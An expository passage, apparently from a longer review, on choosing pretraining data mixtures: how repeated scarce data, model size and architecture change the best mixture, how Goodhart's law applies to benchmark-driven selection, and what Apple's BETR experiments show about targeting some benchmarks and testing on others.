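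Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how far this can mislead a developer. They combined web text with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles, and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on unseen WikiText articles. When they trained a 1.17-billion-parameter model on 232 million tokens, the best mixture was all WikiText, which meant two passes through it. When they trained the same model on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was only 15% WikiText, or about five passes. Using the shorter run's mixture for the longer run would have meant 32 passes.

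Their remedy is to shrink the scarce dataset in proportion to the run. For a run one sixteenth as long, they kept one sixteenth of WikiText, so that any given share of WikiText in the mixture repeated the data as many times as it would in the full run. The best share in the short run was then within 10 percentage points of the best share in the full run, compared with 85 points without the adjustment. With biomedical abstracts from PubMed instead of WikiText, the error fell from 70 points to 15.

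The improvement looks smaller against a more careful baseline. Extrapolating from unadjusted runs of two different lengths gave an error of only 9 points on WikiText, though it used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of 6%. Zhou and colleagues also measured loss only on the scarce text, so their results don't show how much benchmark scores would fall.

They always used the same size of model in the short and long runs, but they repeated the experiment at several sizes. The best number of passes in the full run fell from about 24 for a 30-million-parameter model to about 5 for the 1.17-billion-parameter one. A developer who used the smaller model as a proxy would choose about 75% WikiText, even if the proxy trained for as long as the large model. The adjustment also raised the prediction error for 30-million-parameter models from 25 points to 55, because those models needed so many passes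 that the reduced dataset left them too little to learn from. This problem could affect Olmix, which uses proxies of that size, although a mixture of many large domains would normally repeat less.

A larger study from Apple explains why a good share for one run may be a bad share for another. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters. In one set of runs, they mixed 50 million tokens of German with abundant English and measured loss on German. The best share of German was 9.5% for a 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter one. The share fell fivefold because the larger model's run was about five times as long. Each model trained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to about 20 passes over the German data.

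Their formula gives each further pass less value than the one before. Training for $r$ passes on the scarce domain is worth the same as training once on

$$D_T = D_{\text{target}}\Big(1 + r_1\big(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\big)\Big)$$

fresh tokens, where $r_1$ is a constant fitted to the runs. If $r_1$ were 10, five passes would be worth about 4.3 passes of fresh text, and 20 passes would be worth about 9.5. No number of passes could be worth more than 11. A repetition cap approximates this more crudely, because it counts every pass up to the limit as fresh and forbids the rest.

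The complete formula predicts loss on the scarce domain from effective data:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-h)D_{\text{total}} + \tau D_T, \qquad L = E + \frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \gamma h.$$

The first term of $D_{\text{eff}}$ counts the generic text, which never repeats, and $\tau$ is the relative value of the scarce text. $E$, $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are also fitted constants. Sedova and colleagues used the formula to choose $h$, then asked how much sooner a run with the best $h$ would have reached the same loss. By that measure, the median choice wasted 26% of the training tokens. Choosing $h$ with a formula that treated repeated text as new wasted 88%.

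In these experiments, the best number of passes reached 15 to 20, well above the usual advice of about four. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the generic text, which keeps supplying new material. A cap of four may therefore be too strict for a developer who cares mainly about the scarce domain. Applying this to a large general-purpose model would be risky, though, because the best number of passes fell as model size increased and the study didn't measure loss on the generic text.

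Repetition can do much more damage when most of the mixture is scarce text. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) fixed the scarce share at 80% and varied the number of passes by changing the length of training. With Proof-Pile-2, a mathematical dataset, 16 passes worked better than eight at 50 million parameters but worse at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, the loss was about 0.52 nats (a unit of loss based on natural logarithms) lower with eight passes than with 16, for half the training.

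Wang and Kanamori also tested reusing the best number of passes for an 80-million-parameter model at 520 million parameters. The loss was 0.85 nats higher than necessary on PubMed and 2.49 nats higher on court opinions. On average, the model gave each token less than half the probability it could have given on PubMed, and about a twelfth on court opinions. The researchers had more success when they used the trend across three small model sizes to pick three candidates to test at full size. On both datasets, one of the three was the best of the seven options they measured.

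Architecture may also matter. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that these models are more sensitive to repeated data when they use a smaller fraction of their parameters. A repetition cap that works for a dense proxy model could therefore allow too much repetition for a mixture of experts.

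### Why a larger model may need a different balance

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, which introduces the CAMEL method, treats training as a competition between domains for a model's limited capacity. In its experiments on a blend of mathematics and general knowledge, the loss on mathematics fell quickly at medium model sizes, while much of the improvement on knowledge came at larger sizes. The best mixture for a small model may therefore give too little weight to knowledge for a larger one.

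If each dataset is treated as a separate domain, CAMEL's formula for the loss of a model of size $M$ is

$$L(p, M) = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{p_i^{\alpha_i} M^{\beta_i}}.$$

With two domains and the same $\alpha$ for both, setting the slope to zero gives the best ratio of their shares:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{K_1}{K_2}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)} M^{(\beta_2 - \beta_1)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

The best ratio is the same at every model size only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. Otherwise, as models grow, the best ratio shifts toward the domain whose loss falls more slowly.

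In CAMEL's fitted mixtures, the share of knowledge data rises with model size, while the shares of mathematics and code fall. CAMEL attributes this to larger models absorbing knowledge more efficiently. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the simplified formula, in which a faster fall in loss would reduce a domain's share. CAMEL's full method also converts losses into benchmark accuracy, which may explain the discrepancy.

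The developers fitted CAMEL to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million were active for each token. They then tested its mixture in a late stage of pretraining on a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The weighted average on seven target benchmarks was 53.2%, compared with 51.4% for a mixture optimised on small models and used unchanged, and 49.6% for one designed by hand. With weights that emphasised mathematics, CAMEL's lead over the unchanged mixture grew to 4.9 points. Adjusting the mixture for model size seems to help, but the unchanged mixture also beat the one designed by hand.

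### From the score to the ability

Predicting the large model's score accurately reveals little about what a higher score means. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. Here, the regularity is that models with higher benchmark scores are usually more capable. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a measure can weaken its connection to the goal.

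The regressional variant is a more general form of the optimizer's curse. If a measure equals the goal plus noise, choosing the highest value also selects for noise. For a benchmark, the noise includes anything that raises the score without adding ability, such as a lucky training run or familiarity with one test's style. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because it affects every imperfect measure.

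In the extremal variant, optimisation leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Sometimes the fitted relationship was only a local approximation, as when a surrogate is applied to mixtures far from those in its swarm. In other cases the process changes, as when text that helps for the first few passes causes overfitting after thirty.

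The causal variant arises when someone raises the measure in a way that affects the goal less, or not at all. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both rise, but each score then predicts the other less well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives another example. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a model trained to score answers may reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

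Similarly, adding how-to pages could raise a model's HellaSwag score more than it improves the model's common sense, if the model mainly learns WikiHow's style.

The adversarial variant requires another agent with different goals. It doesn't apply to the search for a mixture, because documents have no goals, but it could apply between developers and customers. If customers choose models by benchmark scores, a developer can profit from a higher score even if the model is no more useful.

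### How much of a selected gain is general?

A simple model shows how large the regressional effect could be. Let a mixture's gain on the target benchmark be $\Delta = g + s$, where $g$ is a general part that would also appear on other tests of the ability, and $s$ is specific to this test. Suppose that across mixtures the two parts are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The expected general part of an observed gain is then

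$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid \Delta] = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the variances of the two parts. If each part supplies half the variance, a selected gain of 2 points contains, on average, 1 point of general improvement. The developer should therefore expect about 1 point on a different test of the same ability. Individual mixtures will vary. If each part has a standard deviation of 1 point, there is about an 8% chance that a mixture with a 2-point gain brought no general improvement at all.

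Averaging over several tests of the same ability helps if their test-specific parts are independent. Averaging five tests cuts the variance of the test-specific part to a fifth, and about 1.7 points of a 2-point average gain are then general. Averaging helps much less if the tests share a format or a source, because their test-specific parts then tend to rise together.

In this model, searching harder is always worthwhile because half of any gain is general. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether this holds more generally depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. If such gaps are common enough, optimising the measure further can become useless or even harmful.

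For example, suppose the general part still has a standard deviation of 1 point, but the specific part is zero for 99% of mixtures and 10 points for the other 1%, perhaps because those mixtures include a cluster of pages from the test's source. A 2-point gain would then almost certainly be general, but a 10-point gain would almost certainly be specific, so the highest-scoring mixtures in the search would be the least reliable guides to general capability. They could also make the model worse overall, because the extra pages would displace more useful text.

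### Can a few dozen numbers overfit a benchmark?

A defender of these methods can reply that a mixture is too simple to encode a benchmark's answers. With 24 topics, the developer chooses 23 shares, since the last follows from the others. In steps of one percentage point, there are about $2^{82}$ possible mixtures, so choosing one conveys at most 82 bits of information. The answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so the shares could encode the answers to at most 41 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions.

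The argument rules out memorising a large benchmark through the shares themselves. It also implies that a developer is unlikely to gain much from which questions happen to be in a large test. But this protection depends on the size of the test as well as the number of shares. Suppose 128 equally good models each answer about half of MMLU's questions correctly. If their successes are independent, the luckiest will score about 1.1 points above its true level. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, the luckiest of 128 models that each solve a quarter would score nearly 9 points too high. The actual effect should be smaller, because real models tend to succeed on the same problems and most searches average many tasks.

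The argument is much weaker against other kinds of narrow gain, because each share controls an enormous amount of text. In a run of 6 trillion tokens, one percentage point is 60 billion tokens. If a domain contains copies of test items, raising its share from 1% to 5% exposes the model to them five times as often. The documents already contain the answers, so the shares don't have to encode them. Raising a domain's share can also expose the model to more of a test's vocabulary, format and favourite subjects. Even changing a single number can specialise the model, as in the two-domain example, where it improved the code task at the expense of the common-sense task.

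Finer domains give the developer more freedom to fit the mixture to a test. Wettig and colleagues' 24 topics and 24 formats would make 576 domains if every combination had its own share. BETR, Apple's benchmark-targeted method, ranks individual documents, so counting the shares of a few large domains does not show how closely its selection can match a test.

### What each explanation predicts

The simple model can be extended to separate specialisation from a general gain. Let the gain on test $j$ of ability $a$ be

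$$\Delta_j = u + v_a + s_j,$$

where $u$ is common to all abilities, $v_a$ applies to every test of ability $a$, and $s_j$ applies to one test only. A general gain consists mainly of $u$. Specialisation means that $v_a$ is positive for the targeted ability and negative for others. In a benchmark-specific gain, most of the improvement is in $s_j$.

| Explanation | A different test of the same ability | Tests of other abilities |
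|---|---|---|
| General gain | Rises by a similar amount | Most rise |
| Specialisation | Rises by a similar amount | Some fall |
| Benchmark-specific gain | Hardly changes | No consistent rise, and some may fall |

A developer needs both further tests of the targeted ability and tests of other abilities. Tests of the same ability can't distinguish a general gain from specialisation in that ability, and a fall in common-sense scores can accompany either a real improvement in mathematics or a narrow gain on one mathematics benchmark.

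Most real gains will probably be partly general and partly specific. Suppose a mixture raises its target, a mathematics test, by 2 points, other mathematics tests by 1.2 and tests of other abilities by 0.4. If points are comparable across tests and $v_a$ is close to zero for the other abilities, about 0.4 points of the target's gain are general, 0.8 are specific to mathematics and 0.8 are specific to the test. Some of the test-specific gain may be luck from selecting the best-scoring mixture, which would disappear if the developer retrained the model with a new random seed.

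A held-out test can't distinguish these explanations if the model is still guessing on it.

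## What happened when researchers targeted benchmarks openly and tested on others?

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, an Apple study from July 2025, comes close to a design that can separate specialisation from benchmark-specific gains. The researchers trained more than 500 models, targeted the data at either ten common benchmarks or 39 different ones, and tested the longest-trained models on both sets.

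### How BETR chooses documents

The team's method, BETR, finds web pages that resemble a benchmark's examples. It joins each example's question and answer into one short text and turns that text into a vector. It also turns each document in a sample of 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, into a vector. As in CLIMB, texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

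For each example $i$, BETR then ranks all 10 million documents from nearest to farthest. If document $j$ has rank $r_{ij}$, its score depends only on its best rank for any example:

$$\min_i \, r_{ij}.$$

Suppose a page on bicycle repair is the 40th nearest to a question about a loose chain but far from every other example. It scores better than a page that is the 5,000th nearest to a thousand examples. To reach the top tenth, a page needs to be among the roughly 200 nearest to at least one of the more than 14,000 examples. Even these pages are only moderately similar to the example, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

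Comparing every page in the pool with every example would take too much computation, so the team trained a fast classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample using only words and pairs of neighbouring words. They ran it over the whole pool and kept the highest-scoring documents until they had 10% of the tokens.

Accuracy on the ten targets was 62.2% when the team scored each document by its single best match among the examples. It fell to 58.2% when they used the document's average relevance to all the examples, and to 59.5% when they replaced the separate examples with one average vector per benchmark. Both alternatives favour pages near the middle of a benchmark's subject matter, so they probably select a less varied set.

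Selecting data with a classifier trained to tell benchmark examples from web pages also did worse. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but training on the data it selected gave an accuracy of only 59.7%. Presumably it could recognise benchmark questions by their format, so it learned little about content. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found a similar problem in a quality filter that used a set of chatbot instructions as its model of good text. The instructions were shorter than typical web pages, and the filter learned to prefer short documents. BETR's classifier compares web pages only with other web pages, so it is less likely to make this kind of mistake.

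### From documents to domain shares

BETR keeps or discards individual documents, whereas a mixture sets each domain's share and draws documents from the domain at random. In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues describe selecting by document as more flexible, but say it usually takes more compute on a large corpus.

Any selection of documents also changes the mixture, because it contains more of some topics than the pool does. But the mixture alone may not reproduce the selection's benefits, as Wettig and colleagues found with the DCLM filter. Mixtures defined over finer domains come closer. Random pages in the same topic and format proportions as FineWeb-Edu's gave 84% of that filter's average gain, while matching only the topics gave 29% and only the formats 33%.

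Selecting documents also changes the data more drastically than changing the mixture does. Perplexity on ordinary web pages rose from 12.1 to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu, but only to 12.9 with random pages in the same topic and format proportions. With the DCLM filter it rose to 14.0, compared with 12.5 for random pages in matching proportions. BETR's gains and side effects are therefore both likely to be larger than a mixture search could produce on the same web pages. The pattern of gains and losses across tests should carry over to mixture searches better than their size.

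BETR also avoids some of the problems of a mixture search. It uses no proxies or surrogate and doesn't choose the best-scoring candidate from thousands, so luck should contribute little to its scores. The team did compare settings by their accuracy on the ten main benchmarks, but tried only a few options for each setting. However, both data pools are English web text, so the experiments can't show the effect of replacing some web text with data from a large code collection.

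### Gains on the targets

The ten "Core" benchmarks are MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (both trivia tests), LAMBADA (predicting the final word of a passage) and WinoGrande (identifying what an ambiguous word refers to). The 39 "Noncore" benchmarks come from the DCLM project's evaluation suite, excluding any that overlap with Core. They include GSM8K, reading tests, law-school admission questions and simple arithmetic.

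The team drew documents from two pools. DCLM-RefinedWeb holds 24 trillion tokens of lightly filtered web text. Nemotron-CC holds 6.3 trillion, of which 1.9 trillion are a language model's rewrites of web pages. For each pool, they compared BETR with DCLM's quality filter and with using the whole pool ("unfiltered" below). For Nemotron-CC, they also compared it with using only the documents that the pool's makers had rated as high quality.

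For each dataset, the team trained 53 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. They fitted a curve for each benchmark's BPB,

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. An S-shaped curve then converts BPB into accuracy. From these curves they read off how much compute each dataset needs to reach a given accuracy. The compute multiplier is the baseline's compute divided by BETR's, averaged over the range of accuracies that both reach.

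When BETR targeted Core using RefinedWeb, its compute multiplier on Core was 1.8 over DCLM's filter and 4.7 over unfiltered data. On Nemotron-CC, the multipliers were 2.5 over DCLM's filter, 2.8 over the high-quality documents and 4.7 over unfiltered data. The team then trained models with about 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, well beyond the range of the fitted curves. On RefinedWeb, the BETR model averaged 66.5% on Core, compared with 64.8% for DCLM's filter. Accuracy rises slowly with compute, so a lead of 1.7 points can take a lot of extra training to match. The lead is also unlikely to be luck, because ten models trained on 140 billion tokens of the same data with different random seeds had Core averages with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points.

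Gains were much larger on some benchmarks than on others. Compared with unfiltered Nemotron-CC, the multiplier was 10.4 on ARC-Easy and 9.5 on PIQA, but 2.8 on WebQuestions and 1.8 on WinoGrande. The team suggests that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. For example, a page about photosynthesis can help directly with a school science question, whereas almost any well-written page helps a model work out what a pronoun refers to.

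### One benchmark at a time

The team also used BETR to target each Core benchmark separately. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens from RefinedWeb.

| Target | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | ARC-Easy | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 56.1 | 78.2 | 27.4 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 82.0 | 28.7 | 74.1 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
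| PIQA | 60.5 | 82.6 | 27.0 | 75.3 | 17.3 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 74.1 | 53.0 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 58.4 | 81.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 75.1 | 42.2 | 76.6 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 81.3 | 48.9 | 79.7 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Targeting HellaSwag raised the HellaSwag score by 5.4 points but cut the TriviaQA score by more than half. Targeting MMLU raised the MMLU score by 25.6 points but lowered the HellaSwag score by 5.3. For five of the ten benchmarks, targeting that benchmark alone produced a lower average score than using unfiltered data. Targeting all ten together produced smaller gains on most benchmarks than targeting each one alone, but by far the best average.

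These results also indicate roughly how much of each gain is specific to one test. If the gain on HellaSwag reflects a better grasp of everyday situations, data chosen for a different test of that ability should produce much of the same gain. The next table compares targeting each benchmark with targeting the other single benchmark that raised its score most. The last column gives the share of the gain over unfiltered data that the other target achieved.

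| Test | Unfiltered | Targeting the test itself | Best other target | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 71.2 | 75.5 | 75.7 (WinoGrande) | 105% |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.0 | 51.4 | 51.2 (SciQ) | 98% |
| ARC-Easy | 72.3 | 81.1 | 80.6 (SciQ) | 94% |
| PIQA | 78.2 | 82.6 | 82.0 (HellaSwag) | 86% |
| MMLU | 27.4 | 53.0 | 48.4 (ARC-Challenge) | 82% |
| HellaSwag | 56.1 | 61.5 | 60.5 (PIQA) | 81% |
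| SciQ | 94.0 | 95.9 | 95.5 (ARC-Easy) | 79% |
| WinoGrande | 68.4 | 72.2 | 70.6 (LAMBADA) | 58% |
| TriviaQA | 33.7 | 48.8 | 41.8 (WebQuestions) | 54% |
| WebQuestions | 19.8 | 27.6 | 23.1 (TriviaQA) | 42% |

For seven of the ten tests, the best of the nine other targets gave about four fifths of the gain or more. This is good evidence against pure specialisation, since a purely benchmark-specific gain would disappear when the data were chosen for a different test. Using the best of nine slightly inflates the shares, and those for WinoGrande and WebQuestions are unreliable because scores on these tests vary by more than a point between identical runs.

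The trivia results suggest a narrower gain. A model has to have read about a particular singer or battle to answer a question on it, so targeting TriviaQA probably selects pages on subjects common in TriviaQA. The model gains real knowledge, but less of it helps with questions from another source.

MMLU's gain of 25.6 points also needs careful interpretation, because the standard version of the test asks for the letter of the correct option, and small models often can't answer in this format at all. After 140 billion tokens, the model trained on unfiltered data scored barely above guessing, but after 1.4 trillion it scored 54.6%. Over the same range, the Core-targeted data's lead over unfiltered data shrank from 21.5 points to 8.0. Much of the early gain therefore came from an ability that would have appeared anyway with more training.

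### What the integrity checks exclude

The team used BETR to target the benchmarks' training examples and tested the models on separate test items. As a check, they also targeted the test items. Models averaged 62.4% on Core when the test items were the target and 62.3% when the training examples were, so targeting the test items gave almost no advantage.

They also removed copies of Core test items from RefinedWeb. They searched for matching runs of 8 to 13 words, deleted up to 200 characters on either side of each match, and discarded documents with too many matches. The average was 62.5% without this step and 62.3% with it, a difference within the noise.

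Together these checks make it unlikely that the gains come from memorised test questions. But because training and test examples are so alike, BETR should pick nearly the same pages whichever set it uses, and the two scores should match whether the model has gained a broad ability or only improved at one benchmark. Word matching also misses paraphrases, so the team didn't try to clean Nemotron-CC, which includes rewritten pages. A gain could also come largely from shared vocabulary. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, partly by rerunning BETR.

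### Aiming at 39 benchmarks and testing on ten others

A developer who wants a generally capable model could target many benchmarks and reserve the usual ones for testing. The team tried this by using BETR to target the 39 Noncore benchmarks and measuring accuracy on Core.

On Core, this data had a compute multiplier of 3.1 over unfiltered RefinedWeb, compared with 2.6 for DCLM's filter. On Nemotron-CC, the multipliers were 3.0 and 1.9. After 1.4 trillion training tokens, this data averaged 65.0% on Core and DCLM's filter 64.8% on RefinedWeb, effectively a tie, and the averages on Nemotron-CC were 66.6% and 65.9%. A method with no access to the Core benchmarks therefore did at least as well on them as a filter whose makers refined it by checking benchmark scores.

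The average includes two clear losses. On RefinedWeb, the compute multiplier over unfiltered data was 0.7 on HellaSwag and 0.5 on PIQA, and on Nemotron-CC it was 0.6 and 0.4. A multiplier of 0.5 means that training on the selected data took twice as much compute as training on unfiltered data to reach the same score. The 39 targets include eight tests of common sense, but evidently none that leads BETR to select the how-to and household pages that help with HellaSwag and PIQA. No benchmark is in both the target and evaluation sets, but some are closely related. On both pools, the three largest gains were on MMLU and the two ARC science tests, perhaps partly because the targets include OpenBookQA, which also tests science.

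The number of targets also mattered. The team put the 39 benchmarks in two random orders and targeted the first 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or all 39. Accuracy on Core stayed flat up to five targets and then rose steadily, in both orders and on both pools. The team attributes this to diversity. But a longer list is also more likely to include a benchmark similar to one of the Core tests, such as OpenBookQA or the *Jeopardy!* quiz questions, and two random orders aren't enough to separate these explanations. Both favour a long list for a developer who can't predict which abilities users will need.

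To test whether benchmarks make better targets than text that people consider good, the team also ran BETR with several ordinary text collections as targets. The scores are Core averages after training on 140 billion tokens from RefinedWeb.

| Target | Core average |
|---|---|
| GitHub code | 52.3% |
| arXiv papers | 52.6% |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9% |
| None (unfiltered) | 56.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 56.3% |
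| Reddit explanations and chatbot instructions | 60.2% |
| DeepMind Math | 60.4% |
| 39 Noncore benchmarks | 60.9% |

Targeting Wikipedia, which the developers of GPT-3 and The Pile deliberately favoured, made no difference. Targeting DeepMind Math, a set of automatically generated school mathematics problems, helped almost as much as targeting 39 benchmarks, even though Core contains very little mathematics. The benchmarks led by only half a point, which could be noise. The three most successful targets consist largely of questions or requests with direct answers, so BETR may gain much of its advantage by finding pages that explain things. Stack Exchange doesn't fit this explanation well, but its answers are often long and technical.

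### Aiming at ten benchmarks and testing on 39 others

The reverse experiment gave a less encouraging result. The table shows average accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Data | RefinedWeb: Core | RefinedWeb: Noncore | Nemotron-CC: Core | Nemotron-CC: Noncore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| High-quality documents | – | – | 65.7 | 47.7 |
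| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

BETR aimed at Core came first on Core in both pools. On Noncore, the team describes it as third, behind BETR aimed at Noncore and DCLM's filter. It was third of five in the Nemotron-CC pool, 3.5 points above unfiltered data. But in the RefinedWeb pool it tied with unfiltered data for last place, so selecting the data brought no average benefit on Noncore.

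The two datasets that beat BETR aimed at Core on Noncore both had an advantage there. BETR aimed at Noncore used every available example, including the test items, and the team had removed only Core test items from RefinedWeb. The check on Core suggests that using test items matters little, but nobody repeated it on Noncore. DCLM's filter has a less direct advantage, because its makers tuned it on benchmarks and the Noncore tests come from their own evaluation suite. The 2.1-point gap on RefinedWeb is therefore between data aimed at Core and data probably tuned, at least in part, on Noncore. The high-quality Nemotron-CC documents don't have this connection to the DCLM suite, and BETR aimed at Core beat them on Noncore by 0.8 points.

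The overlap between methods' selections poorly predicted how similar their models' results would be. BETR targeted at Noncore shared only 32% of its top RefinedWeb documents with DCLM's filter, yet the resulting models scored almost the same on both suites. The two versions of BETR shared 47% of their top documents but produced models with different strengths.

### Is this Goodhart's law?

The team interprets the reversal as an example of Goodhart's law, writing that the Core benchmarks "cease to be good proxies for general capability when directly optimized". The averages partly support this, since in both pools the datasets that nobody had aimed at Core with BETR rank in the same order on Core and Noncore. A higher Core average is therefore a reliable sign of a higher Noncore average only when nobody has selected data for Core.

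That leaves open whether the models gained real but narrow abilities or only became better at ten particular tests. The next table breaks the Noncore results down by type of test and shows how many percentage points BETR aimed at Core was ahead (+) or behind (−).

| Tests | Number | RefinedWeb: against unfiltered | RefinedWeb: against DCLM's filter | Nemotron-CC: against unfiltered | Nemotron-CC: against DCLM's filter |
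|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 10 | +3.2 | +1.7 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Common sense | 8 | +0.7 | −1.6 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| World knowledge | 4 | +1.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −1.5 |
| Language understanding | 4 | +3.5 | −2.1 | +3.7 | −2.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 8 | +0.3 | −2.4 | +5.7 | −2.1 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 15 | −1.7 | −2.6 | +2.8 | −3.2 |

Core covers common sense, world knowledge and language understanding. It has no test devoted to reading comprehension or symbolic problem solving (mathematics, logic and similar puzzles). If the gains are specialised, scores should rise on the Noncore task types that Core also covers and fall on some of the others.

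The comparison with unfiltered RefinedWeb roughly matches this prediction. All three related types improved, reading comprehension barely changed, and symbolic problem solving got worse. Compared with unfiltered Nemotron-CC, every type improved, which looks more like a general gain. Neither comparison fits a benchmark-specific gain, which would have left the related types almost unchanged.

BETR compared less favourably with DCLM's filter, leading by 1.6 or 1.7 points on Core but trailing on nearly every Noncore type, including the related ones. If the related types test the same abilities as Core, BETR's lead is largely specific to the Core benchmarks.

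But a label such as "common sense" may cover several abilities. On RefinedWeb, targeting Noncore with BETR raised the average on Noncore's eight common-sense tests from 69.1% to 71.2% but lowered HellaSwag from 60.5% to 58.3%. HellaSwag and PIQA mostly concern physical activities and household objects, while several of the eight tests concern social situations, stories or elementary science. Data can therefore improve one kind of common sense while weakening another. The single-target experiments are consistent with this, since targeting PIQA produced most of HellaSwag's gain and targeting HellaSwag produced most of PIQA's.

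World knowledge is harder to judge because it has only four tests. Two are versions of GPQA, graduate-level science questions on which a model of this size is probably close to guessing. Scores on symbolic problem solving are also low, between 20.8% and 28.7%, and many of its tests are multiple-choice. The team measured run-to-run variation only on Core, so one-point differences on these smaller groups may mean little.

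The Noncore average is also an uneven measure of general capability, because 15 of its 39 tests are symbolic problem solving. Those tests account for about half of the 2.1-point gap between BETR aimed at Core and DCLM's filter on RefinedWeb. If the five types of test counted equally, BETR aimed at Core would be 0.8 points ahead of unfiltered data instead of tied with it, but still 1.9 points behind DCLM's filter.

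The most plausible explanation is that BETR mainly specialised the models in abilities narrower than the usual labels suggest, with a further test-specific gain that was probably largest for trivia. If so, the Core average still failed to measure general capability, which is what the team's appeal to Goodhart's law requires. The specialisation is much weaker evidence that the individual scores became misleading. A model that did better on PIQA probably was better at everyday physical reasoning, but a developer would be wrong to assume that it had also improved at arithmetic.

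### Looser filters for larger models

All these comparisons kept 10% of the tokens. The team also tried keeping 3%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, always ranking documents by similarity to Core. Small models did best with the strictest filter. The best choice was 3% below about $10^{21}$ training operations and 10% around $10^{22}$, and the fitted curves predict that it will be 30% beyond $10^{23}$. The team summarised the trend as

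$$F_{\text{opt}}(C) = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25},$$

where $F_{\text{opt}}$ is the best percentage of tokens to keep and $C$ is the number of operations. By this formula, a run with 16 times as much compute should keep twice as large a share of the data.

They argue that a larger model can learn from more varied and noisier text, while a small one has to concentrate on the most relevant pages. Repetition can't be the cause, because the smaller runs had enough fresh text even at 3%. The trend was weaker on RefinedWeb, where the exponent was 0.14 and the predicted best share at $10^{23}$ operations was only 10%. It was also weaker when the team kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it for longer, which suggests that model size matters as well as training length.

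Nait Saada and colleagues, also at Apple, looked for the same trend in ordinary quality filters and found no clear one after allowing for noise. They suggest that BETR's trend comes from extrapolation. This is a fair objection to the 30% figure, since no run used to fit the curves exceeded $10^{22}$ operations, but the change from 3% to 10% lies mostly within the range the BETR team measured. The largest configuration Nait Saada and colleagues list, with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, takes just under $10^{21}$ operations. Below that level, 3% was always the best of BETR's four settings, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

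In a Stanford study, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the extreme case of looser filtering by starting from raw web pages, without even the light cleaning that produced BETR's "unfiltered" RefinedWeb pool. They applied five filters to a 670-million-token sample and trained models on the raw sample and each filtered version for as many passes as helped. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the raw sample did worse than those trained on four of the filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing. From 330 million parameters upward, models trained on the raw sample eventually did better than those trained on any filtered version. Even documents with their words in random order improved a 330-million-parameter model after enough training, presumably because related words still appeared together.

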